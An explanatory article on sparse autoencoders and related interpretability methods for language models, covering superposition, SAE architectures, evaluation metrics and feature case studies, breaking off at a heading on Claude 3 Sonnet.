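# Sparse autoencoders, automatic feature labelling and hidden knowledge in language models

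## What problem were these methods built to solve?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers design the training procedure, but they do not write the rules that the trained network follows. Those rules are encoded in billions of numbers set during training. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what such a network has learned by examining its internals as well as its output. Part of the motive is safety. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues point out that tests of behaviour can confirm that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, and that some intentions may never show in a model's output.

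Much of this work addresses three problems. The first is to identify a model's features, the meaningful units into which its internal state can be divided. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that researchers train on a larger model's internal numbers, are one way to do this. The second is to work out what each feature means. A large model can yield millions of features, too many for people to inspect, so researchers have language models write the labels. The third is to find information that a model represents or uses but does not state when asked, and researchers use elicitation methods to look for it.

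Goodfire, an interpretability company, says its team helped pioneer research directions including sparse autoencoders, automatic feature interpretation and the extraction of knowledge from superhuman models. An earlier Goodfire page, *About Us*, named the superhuman model as AlphaZero, a chess-playing program.

### One prompt through one model

In 2020, a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist ran part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract through GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, for a post titled *interpreting GPT*. The passage includes the prompt "We train GPT-3, an aut". GPT-2 processes text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. Common words are usually one token each, and rarer ones are split into pieces. "GPT" splits into "G" and "PT", and "autoregressive", the word cut off at the end of the prompt, splits into "aut" and "oregressive". The prompt is nine tokens long, and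 the model's only task is to give every token in the vocabulary a probability of being the tenth.

It starts by swapping each token for a list of numbers, 1,600 of them in the version nostalgebraist used. The nine lists then pass through 48 layers. GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind most current language models, and in a transformer each layer computes something from the lists and adds the result back in. Researchers call the running list for each token the residual stream, because every layer reads from it and adds to it. If $h_\ell$ is the list for one token after layer $\ell$, then

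$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

The two added terms come from the layer's two parts, attention and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer). Attention carries information between positions, so the list at "aut" can include information from the preceding "GPT-3, an". The MLP works on each position separately. After the last layer, the unembedding uses the list at "aut" to score every token in the vocabulary. These scores, called logits, are then converted into probabilities.

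An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. For this short prompt, the residual stream alone gives 432 activations when recorded after each of the 48 layers, or 691,200 numbers in total.

Researchers first hoped to find something readable in the MLPs' own activations. Each hidden unit of an MLP is a neuron. It takes a weighted sum of the incoming list, adds a constant and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function to get its activation. In the original transformer that function was ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. The neuron then multiplies its own fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

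### Why single neurons proved hard to read

It was natural to hope that each neuron represented one thing, and in image models many do. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and found good evidence that some of its neurons detect curves at a particular angle. When they optimised an image to excite such a neuron, curves appeared. When they rotated a photograph that excited it, its response faded and the neuron for the next angle began to respond. They also set the weights by hand to carry out the curve-detecting procedure they thought they had found, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals.

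Another InceptionV1 neuron, number 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The images that excite it most show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, which is evidence against a subtle common trait such as roundness or shine. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

Polysemantic neurons are hard to label, and they cause more trouble when tracing a computation from layer to layer. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one connection between them stands for 25 possible relations, which nobody can examine separately.

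Language models seem to be worse in this respect. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. An analyst would learn very little from seeing that neuron fire on "aut". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) said that neurons with one clean meaning seem rare in large language models. That view stood for several years, but recent work has reopened the question.

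Individual slots in the residual stream are even harder to interpret. Someone could apply one fixed rotation to every list in the stream and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate. The model's output would stay the same, but each of the 1,600 slots would hold a different number, so there is no reason to expect any one slot to mean anything. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for units in places such as the MLP, where the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, which gives some reason to treat individual units as special.

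### Concepts as directions

If single numbers in an activation have no clear meaning, combinations of them might. A direction defines such a combination by assigning a weight to each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results measures how far the activation points in that direction. A single neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

The best-known example is older than the transformer. In word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words, Mikolov and colleagues found that one can take the list for "king", subtract "man", add "woman" and arrive near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. The linear representation hypothesis extends this to the inside of a network. Concepts correspond to directions, and an activation is roughly a sum of them:

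$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly that concept is present. For example, the activation at "aut" might combine a lot of "middle of a word", some "technical prose" and a little "machine learning" (these labels are invented).

One reason to expect models to store concepts as directions is that every neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of its input, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in one step. A concept stored in some other form would generally take more than one layer to extract. But the hypothesis has exceptions, since some quantities lie along curves and some concepts take up several dimensions. Barez and colleagues regard it as an approximation that holds in some settings, which is probably the safest view.

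### More concepts than dimensions

A list of 1,600 numbers allows only 1,600 directions at right angles to one another, and a model trained on a large part of the web presumably needs far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models store the extra concepts as overlapping directions.

Olah and colleagues had already seen something similar in InceptionV1. One layer contains a neuron for cars, which responds to windows above and wheels below. Instead of keeping a pure car neuron in the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Because the network already had a clean car detector, the mixing can't be due to difficulty telling cars from dogs. Olah and colleagues suggested that it lets the network use fewer neurons, since a later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

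A high-dimensional space has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. In a plane, a third direction has to overlap heavily with the first two, but two random directions in 1,600 dimensions barely overlap. Their overlap is a sum of 1,600 small terms, about half positive and half negative, which nearly cancel. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about $1/\sqrt{1600}$, or 0.025, which puts them within a degree and a half of perpendicular. If every pair only has to stay within 12 degrees of a right angle, a standard probability bound guarantees room for at least eight million directions. For any such tolerance, the number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, a result that Elhage and colleagues connect with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma.

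When one concept is present, every concept whose direction overlaps with it also reads as slightly present. This is called interference, and there is little of it if concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the smallest possible case, in which two concepts share a single number. The first is stored as +1 and the second as −1, so a positive number is read as the first and a negative number as the second. This works whenever only one concept is present, but fails when both are, because they cancel to zero.

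Suppose each concept appears independently in 1 input in 100. The shared code fails only when both appear together, which happens in 1 input in 10,000. A network that used the number only for the first concept would miss the second in 1 input in 100. But sharing the number works only with the nonlinear step that separates positive from negative values. A linear readout captures at most half the variance of each concept, no matter how rare the two are.

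Elhage and colleagues showed that ordinary training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. They trained a tiny network to compress five artificial input properties, some more important than others, into two numbers and then reconstruct all five. When the properties were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in a pentagon.

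Superposition is harder to establish in large language models, where it remains a hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues themselves called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for superposition because they can also arise without it. If two concepts each have their own neuron and the pair of directions is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both concepts, but the directions are still at right angles and nothing is in superposition. Shi and colleagues also describe work by Lecomte and colleagues in which the random starting weights led several concepts to settle on the same neuron even though there were neurons to spare.

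Fitting many directions into a space also doesn't ensure that the concepts can be recovered. Three directions at 120 degrees in a plane are as far apart as three can be, but if all three concepts are equally active, they sum to zero, exactly as if the input were empty. It helps that only a few concepts need to be active at once. Compressed sensing then guarantees, under suitable conditions on the directions, that the strength of each concept can be recovered from far fewer numbers than there are concepts. This guarantee assumes that the directions are known, which they are not in a trained language model.

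### Probes, steering and the logit lens

A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train on labelled activations. Given enough activations labelled "scientific abstract" or "other text", it learns the direction that best separates the two groups. A high score shows that the activations contain the information, but the language model may not use it.

Steering changes a model's activations instead of reading them. Researchers add a multiple of some direction to the residual stream while the model runs and observe the effect on the output. One such direction can make a chat model more or less likely to refuse a request. This is causal evidence that the direction affects refusal, but Barez and colleagues caution that the model may also represent refusal in other ways.

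The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in a 2020 post, applies the unembedding to an intermediate layer as though it were the last, turning an activation into a ranking of possible next tokens. After "aut", the lens gives "oreceptor" (making "autoreceptor") at GPT-2's earlier layers and "oregressive" at later ones. The method works less well on some other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that with BLOOM and a small OPT model, the top-ranked token was often the input token itself in more than half the layers. They proposed learning a separate correction for each layer.

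All of these tools depend on concepts chosen in advance. A probe can find a property only after a person has thought of it and collected examples, and steering needs a direction to start from. The logit lens needs no labels, but it can describe an activation only as a list of candidate next tokens, and much of what a model represents midway through a sentence may not fit that form. Finding concepts that nobody had listed required a method that could learn directions from unlabelled activations.

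## How does a sparse autoencoder find features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that converts an activation into a list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from that list. Training adjusts a large set of directions until a few at a time can rebuild almost any activation, and researchers hope these directions match concepts the language model uses. The general problem is called sparse dictionary learning and is older than language models. Olshausen and Field learned a dictionary from natural images in 1996.

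### Encoder, decoder and loss

Call the activation $x$, a list of $n$ numbers. The encoder computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row of weights for each of the $M$ features. Each feature works like an MLP neuron: the encoder passes a weighted sum plus a constant through $\sigma$, which in the simplest design is ReLU, and the result, $f_i$, is the strength of feature $i$ on that token. The decoder then computes

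$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

where $d_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the direction of feature $i$. Apart from the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$, which plays the part of a typical activation, this is the same sum that the linear representation hypothesis proposes.

Researchers make $M$ larger than $n$, often many times larger, because superposition would pack more concepts into an activation than it has dimensions. But a dictionary that large allows a useless solution. With two features for each number in the activation, one for positive values and one for negative, the network could simply copy its input and learn nothing about concepts. Training therefore minimises a loss with two terms:

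$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows as the SAE uses more features, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used the sum of the features' strengths as the penalty, which is called the L1 penalty. The number of active features is a more obvious choice, but training makes small changes to the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, and a small change usually leaves that number the same. The L1 penalty falls smoothly as any strength falls.

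Halving every feature's strength and doubling the length of every direction would halve the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction. Both teams prevented this by fixing the length of each direction at 1.

### Three directions in a plane

A two-dimensional example shows when the encoder works. Three features have directions of length 1 that lie 120 degrees apart: $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $d_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. The encoder uses the same directions as its weights, with no constants. Each encoder sum is then the dot product of the activation and one direction, which measures how far the activation points along that direction. Any two of these directions have a dot product of −0.5.

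Suppose only the first concept is present, with strength 0.8, so that $x = 0.8\,d_1$. The dot products are 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4. After ReLU, the encoder returns (0.8, 0, 0), and the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly.

Now let the second concept be present too, with strength 0.6. The dot products become

$$0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5, \qquad 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2, \qquad -0.4 - 0.3 = -0.7$$

and the encoder returns (0.5, 0.2, 0). It has picked the right two features but underestimated both, because each direction points partly away from the other. The squared error of the reconstruction is a quarter of the activation's squared length. If the second concept had a strength of only 0.3, its dot product would be −0.1 and it would disappear altogether.

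Other encoder weights could fix this case. When the first concept appears with the second, adding 0.58 times the activation's second coordinate to its first coordinate gives exactly 0.8. When the first concept appears with the third, the encoder would have to subtract 0.58 times the second coordinate instead, and a single weighted sum can't do both.

Recovery therefore depends on sparsity. In a plane, having just two concepts present at once already makes recovery difficult. In 1,600 dimensions, the typical overlap is only 0.025, so more concepts can be present at once. If 20 other concepts are present at strength 1, their overlaps mostly cancel and change the reading of any one feature by about 0.11. With 1,000 present, the change is about 0.8, and an absent concept can look almost as strong as a present one.

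Finding the exact sparse combination behind an activation is computationally hard (NP-hard), and the encoder only approximates it in one step. Bricken and colleagues tried several stronger, iterative methods before choosing the autoencoder, partly because it scales to billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger method could recover features that the language model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder has roughly the same form as a transformer's MLP, so it should have a similar ability to recover features.

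Cunningham and colleagues used the same weights for the encoder and the decoder, as in the example above. Bricken and colleagues let them differ. They found that when several features had similar directions, their encoder weights were further apart than the directions themselves, which helped to distinguish the features. In a replication published with their paper, Neel Nanda found that the median cosine similarity between a feature's encoder weights and its direction was only 0.5.

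### Training one

The first step is to collect activations. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They ran it on 40 million passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, and kept the MLP activations at 250 tokens from each. This gave 10 billion activations, which they shuffled so that each training batch would mix many passages. They trained the autoencoder on just over 8 billion of them, using each only once. More data made the features look sharper and easier to interpret.

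Nobody knows in advance how large the dictionary should be. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features and concentrated on one with 4,096. The larger SAEs kept finding rarer features, so even the largest had probably not found all the features in a very small model. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's activations from 40 billion tokens (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). Larger dictionaries take more compute to train because every feature needs two full lists of weights. A dictionary 100 times as wide as an MLP with 10,000 neurons has about 20 billion parameters, and Bricken and colleagues thought it plausible that training an SAE could take more compute than training the model it describes.

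At each training step, the SAE encodes and decodes a batch of activations, and an optimiser adjusts its weights to lower the loss. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They used batches of 20,480 tokens and raised the sparsity penalty gradually over the first 2,000 steps.

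Some features stop activating during training, and these dead features tend to stay dead. ReLU is flat below zero, so training doesn't adjust a feature that is never active. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 per cent of features died when they took no steps to prevent it. They also cite an Anthropic SAE with 34 million features, of which only 12 million were alive.

Bricken and colleagues restarted dead features. At four points in training, they looked for features that had been inactive for 12,500 steps. They set each one's direction to match an activation that the SAE was rebuilding badly, and gave it small encoder weights so that it would not disrupt the others. Gao and colleagues instead added a loss term that trains dead features to rebuild the error left by the live ones. They also initialised each feature's encoder weights to match its direction. Only 7 per cent of the features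 in their 16-million-feature SAE were dead.

After training, a feature is only a numbered direction. To find out what it responds to, researchers run text through the language model and the SAE, record the feature's strength on every token and read the passages where it was strongest. They should also read passages where it was weaker, because a feature that seems specific in its strongest examples can be much less specific in weaker ones. Bricken and colleagues sampled examples from the whole range of strengths and listed the next tokens that each feature made more likely.

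### How good is the reconstruction?

Researchers usually report three measurements of an SAE. The first is L0, the average number of features active on a token. The fraction of variance explained compares the reconstruction error with the error of always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a score of 0 is no better than guessing the average.

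This treats all errors of the same size alike, though some matter much more to the language model than others. Loss recovered is a more direct test. Researchers replace the real activations with reconstructions while the language model runs and measure how much worse it predicts text. If $L$ is the model's prediction loss, then

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L(\text{reconstruction}) - L(\text{original})}{L(\text{zeros}) - L(\text{original})}$$

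where "zeros" means replacing the activations with zeros.

Loss recovered can make an SAE look much better than it is, because it compares the SAE's reconstructions with wiping out the residual stream, which does enormous damage. In an invented example, the loss is 2 with the original activations, 12 with zeros and 2.2 with reconstructions. The score is 98 per cent, although an increase of 0.2 is large for a language model. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-feature SAE scored 98.2 per cent, but GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computing power. The comparison with training compute is more informative, and it suggests that the SAE left out much of what GPT-4 was using.

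For a dictionary of a given size, allowing more active features improves the reconstruction but gives an analyst more to read on every token. The size of the improvement can depend on how it is measured. When He and colleagues compared SAEs with an L0 of 80 and 160 on Qwen3-1.7B, the two settings explained almost the same amount of variance, but the higher one generally brought the model's predictions closer to normal. The extra features apparently accounted for little of the variation in the activations, but some of that variation was useful to the model.

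A larger dictionary can improve reconstruction at the same L0, but better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better features. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an unlimited dictionary with one active feature per token. It could give every possible activation its own feature and reconstruct everything perfectly without revealing any structure. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working but did not find a satisfactory one.

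### How the L1 penalty shrinks activations

Most of the later designs began as repairs to the L1 penalty. Its main fault shows up in the simplest possible SAE, with one feature whose direction has length 1. If the feature's true strength is $a$, training chooses the $f$ that minimises

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $-2(a - f) + \lambda = 0$, and so

$$f = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

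When $a$ is below $\lambda/2$, the best choice is zero, which usefully switches weak features off. But the penalty also subtracts $\lambda/2$ from every feature that stays on, an effect researchers call shrinkage. With $\lambda = 1$, a true strength of 1 becomes 0.5, even though the SAE could have rebuilt the activation perfectly. A strength of 10 becomes 9.5, so the distortion is proportionally worst for weak features.

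Gao and colleagues tested whether trained SAEs set feature strengths too low. They kept the decoder and the choice of active features fixed, and searched for the strengths that would give the best reconstruction. In SAEs with an L1 penalty, the best strengths were higher on average than those the encoder had produced.

Correcting the feature strengths after training only partly fixes the problem. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, froze an ordinary SAE's directions and learned a new scale and offset for each feature. This removed the shrinkage but improved reconstruction much less than a new design did. The penalty had evidently made the learned directions worse too.

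### From gated to Matryoshka SAEs

An ordinary encoder computes one number for each feature, which determines both whether the feature is active and how strong it is. Only the first of these calls for a sparsity penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed a gated SAE that calculates the two separately. It estimates each feature's strength, then multiplies it by a gate that is either 0 or 1. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate's input. The two calculations share most of their weights, so a gated SAE is only slightly larger than an ordinary one.

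In typical settings, gated SAEs needed about half as many active features to achieve similar reconstruction. Human raters who did not know which design a feature came from found the two kinds about equally interpretable. But a gate that is either 0 or 1 provides no gradient for training, so the design needs an extra reconstruction term, which increases the computation per training step by up to 50 per cent. The user still has to adjust $\lambda$ by trial and error to reach a desired L0.

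Gao and colleagues removed the penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest encoder sums for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the loss is just the squared error. Nothing pushes the strengths down, and the user sets L0 directly by choosing $k$. When Gao and colleagues repeated their search for better strengths on TopK SAEs, they found no general upward shift.

The drawback is that every token must have exactly $k$ active features, although a technical term in a dense sentence probably needs more than the marker at the start of a text, which carries almost no information. Gao and colleagues themselves called the rule "likely suboptimal".

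JumpReLU lets the number of active features vary by giving each feature its own threshold, $\theta$. An encoder sum below the threshold becomes zero, and a sum above it passes through unchanged. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a feature's encoder sum is 1 when its concept is present but can reach 0.3 when the concept is absent. ReLU lets the 0.3 through as a false positive. Subtracting 0.3 from every sum removes the false positive but also reduces the 1 to 0.7. JumpReLU with a threshold just above 0.3 turns the 0.3 into 0 and leaves the 1 unchanged.

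The gated SAE with shared weights is equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) changed the training by penalising the number of active features itself. This number is hard to train on because a tiny shift in a threshold usually makes no difference to a single activation. The shift does affect the average over many activations, because a few encoder sums always lie right at the threshold. Raising the threshold switches those features off, which makes the reconstruction slightly worse but lowers the penalty by $\lambda$ for each one. The training method estimates this trade-off from the encoder sums that fall in a narrow window around the threshold.

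On Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs rebuilt activations better than gated SAEs at the same L0, and at least as well as TopK SAEs. Like TopK SAEs, they produced a few features that were active on more than a tenth of all tokens and were harder to interpret, but these made up less than 0.06 per cent of a dictionary with 131,000 features. Users also had to tune $\lambda$ again, because they could no longer set L0 directly.

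BatchTopK lets the number of active features vary between tokens while keeping the average at a chosen L0. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the limit to a whole batch instead of to each token. With 4,096 activations in a batch and $k = 32$, the SAE keeps the 131,072 largest values wherever they occur. The features active on one token then depend on the other tokens in the batch, which would be awkward in use. After training, the SAE therefore switches to a fixed threshold, which is the smallest value kept in each batch, averaged over several batches.

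Tokens seem to need different numbers of features. In one SAE, Bussmann and colleagues counted a single active feature on some tokens, mostly the marker that opens a text, and more than 80 on others. BatchTopK gave better reconstructions than TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. It also did better than JumpReLU on every measure for GPT-2 Small. On Gemma, BatchTopK's reconstructions had lower squared error than JumpReLU's at every sparsity level, but the model predicted text better with them only at the sparsest setting, $k = 16$.

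All of these designs change how an SAE selects features and estimates their strengths. Matryoshka SAEs address a problem with what the features represent. As a dictionary grows, a broad feature can break up into narrow ones, or a narrow feature can take over some of a broad one's cases, because either change may lower the loss. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues train several dictionaries at once, each nested inside the next like Russian dolls. If the sizes are $m_1 < m_2 < \dots$, the reconstruction loss is

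$$\sum_j \Big\lVert x - \Big(b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i \le m_j} f_i\, d_i\Big) \Big\rVert^2$$

The first $m_1$ features have to reconstruct the activation on their own, as do the first $m_2$, and so on. With so few features, the smallest dictionary does best by learning broad concepts. Later features can add detail, but if they represented those broad concepts instead of the early features, the smallest dictionary's reconstruction would get worse.

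Matryoshka training combines easily with BatchTopK, and *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) used both on MAIRA-2, a radiology model. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Matryoshka SAEs score at or near the top on several tests of whether features are useful, and they continue to perform well as dictionaries grow. But the nesting does not ensure that two training runs will find the same features. Researchers also haven't agreed on a best design. He et al., for example, chose JumpReLU for their 2026 Qwen3 SAEs.

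### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE rebuilds the same activation that it reads, so it describes what a model represents at one point but not how the model computed it. A transcoder is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Its features approximate the MLP's computation, so researchers can trace which earlier features feed into a later one without going through polysemantic neurons. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose found that transcoder features were easier to interpret than SAE features. A crosscoder reads activations from several layers and rebuilds all of them from one shared list of feature strengths. Each feature has a separate direction for each layer, so a concept that persists through the model can appear once instead of as a new feature at every layer. Researchers can also train a crosscoder on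 two models at once, such as a model before and after fine-tuning, to see which features they share.

### Two changes to training from 2026

Recent work has also changed the data that SAEs train on. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one in some cases where both apply. They suspected that absorption happens because some concepts nearly always occur together in text, so the SAE can use fewer active features by merging them. To disrupt these co-occurrences, they replaced a random 30 per cent of the tokens with "..." before running the language model, then trained Matryoshka SAEs on the resulting activations.

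At an L0 of 20, masking raised the absorption score (higher means less absorption) from 86.1 to 88.5 on Pythia-160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 on Gemma 2 2B. Variance explained fell slightly, by 0.9 and 0.4 percentage points respectively. Probes trained on the SAE's features also did somewhat better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but not as well as probes trained directly on the models' activations. Masking seems to help mainly very sparse SAEs. At an L0 of 80 or 160 on Gemma, it slightly lowered the absorption score.

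*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) examines how the loss weights errors in SAEs trained on a model's logits. The output layer amplifies some directions in the final activation more than others. If it multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error in the first adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error on the logits as an equal error in the second. Training then does almost nothing to reduce errors in the weaker direction. Xiao and Wilson removed this scaling before training, without discarding any information that affects the output.

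A test on artificial data used activations generated from 16 known directions in eight dimensions, two active at a time, and measured how closely the learned directions matched the true ones. Removing the scaling raised the average cosine similarity from 0.50 to 0.84 when the sparse structure was present before the amplification, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.48 when the structure was in the amplified values themselves. On three real language models, SAEs trained without the scaling rebuilt the unamplified activations better in all 18 settings, while SAEs trained on ordinary logits rebuilt the logits better in 17 of them. Nobody knows the true directions in a real model, so there is no equivalent way to test which version finds the right features.

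## What have sparse autoencoders found in language models?

One way to test an SAE is to train it on data built from known directions and check whether it finds them. In Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge did this with 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space. Each artificial activation combined about five of the directions at random strengths. After training SAEs with an L1 penalty, they looked for the feature most similar to each true direction $\phi_g$ and averaged these best matches:

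$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\max_j \cos(d_j, \phi_g)$$

MMCS stands for mean max cosine similarity, and $G$ is the number of true directions. A score of 1 means the SAE found every true direction exactly.

The SAEs recovered the directions almost completely, even with up to eight times as many features as needed. Varying the penalty by nearly a factor of ten did little harm, but if the penalty was too weak, an SAE could rebuild the data well from the wrong directions. The test was fairly easy because there were only two directions per dimension.

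The same method gave unclear results on a real language model, a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters. Nobody knew the model's true directions, so the team looked for signs that had accompanied good recovery in the artificial data. One was agreement between SAEs of different sizes, which should contain the same features if they are both right, but often did not. Another was that dead features appeared once a dictionary was larger than necessary, but even the largest dictionary had none. Taken at face value, this implied that the model had more than 100,000 features, though its residual stream had only 256 dimensions. One of the researchers later regretted publishing that figure because many readers had taken it too seriously. The same researcher strongly suspected that the SAEs had not trained for long enough.

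### Better results on small models

Sharkey also worked on the 2023 study by Cunningham and colleagues, which had more success with Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. Their main comparison used residual-stream SAEs with twice as many features as dimensions. A language model wrote a label for each feature, and a second model used the label to predict the feature's strength on other text. Each feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual strengths.

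SAE features scored far higher than random directions in the early layers. They also scored higher than directions from two older methods, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent ones. By layer 4, however, SAE features scored about the same as ICA directions, and in the final layer they scored only slightly higher than the alternatives.

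Cunningham and colleagues also listed the first five features in one dictionary, where the order is arbitrary. The labels were parts of names, actions performed by a subject or object, words beginning with "w", the number 5 (with some names and nouns), and legal terms. Their scores ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. This sample is useful because it was not selected, unlike the striking examples that papers usually show. At least one of the five labels did not help at all in predicting its feature.

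A label that fits the input doesn't show that the language model uses the feature. To test this, the team used sentences in which, for example, Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone. The natural next word is "Bob". They replaced Bob with Vanessa in a second version, recorded its feature strengths, and copied some of them into the model while it processed the original. If $f_j$ and $\bar f_j$ are the strengths of feature $j$ in the original and the altered sentence, the edited activation is

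$$x' = x + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar f_j - f_j)\, d_j$$

where $F$ is the set of features to copy. In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, it took fewer SAE features than PCA components to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the Vanessa sentence. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, which suggests that sparsity helped to isolate the information about names.

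Single features could also have narrow effects. Removing one that responded to apostrophes mainly lowered the score of "s" as the next token, as in "let's". Other features responded to the apostrophes in contractions such as "they'll" and "won't".

These dictionaries still lost a lot of information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. This means the model went from being roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens to as if it were choosing among 40. The method also worked less well on MLPs, where many features died.

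### The evidence for one feature

A month later, Bricken and colleagues published an unusually thorough case for the meaning of a single feature, which they labelled "Arabic script". The feature came from the 4,096-feature dictionary for their one-layer transformer. Arabic script is a convenient choice because it has its own ranges of character codes, so a computer can estimate how likely a piece of text is to be in it.

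The first test was of specificity, which is how often the concept is present when the feature is active. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active. The figure was 98 per cent at activation strengths above 5 and 25 per cent when the feature was barely active, which is still almost 200 times the rate in the training data.

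The evidence was weaker for sensitivity, which is how often the feature is active when the concept is present. The feature was inactive on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and a different feature was active instead. When the tokeniser split an Arabic character in two, the feature was usually active only on the second part, while another feature was active on the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's strength and the computer's estimate was 0.74. "Arabic script" is therefore a good description of when the feature is active, but the transformer's representation of Arabic script includes other features.

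The feature's direction raised the output scores of Arabic characters and of tokens that form parts of them. When the researchers set the feature's strength to zero on Arabic text, the model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens and slightly better at predicting a full stop. When they held it at its maximum after the prompt "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", the text that followed changed in line with the label. The SAE was trained only on activations, without information about their effect on the output, so these results independently support the label. Such results are easier to obtain in a one-layer model, where a feature acts almost directly on the scores for the next token.

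Finally, the researchers checked whether the SAE had just rediscovered a neuron. Only one of the transformer's 512 neurons had any Arabic script among the 20 examples that activated it most strongly, and it had a single instance. The neuron whose activity best matched that of the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic as a small fraction. Someone examining neurons one at a time would probably never have noticed that the model represented Arabic script separately.

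A similar feature appeared in a second transformer with different random starting weights, and the two features' activation strengths had a correlation of 0.91. Bricken and colleagues reported comparable evidence for a feature that responds to DNA sequences. But they chose both features for being easy to check. Most concepts, such as text about fantasy games, have no simple computer test, so few features have been checked this closely.

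### Abstract features in Claude 3 Sonnet

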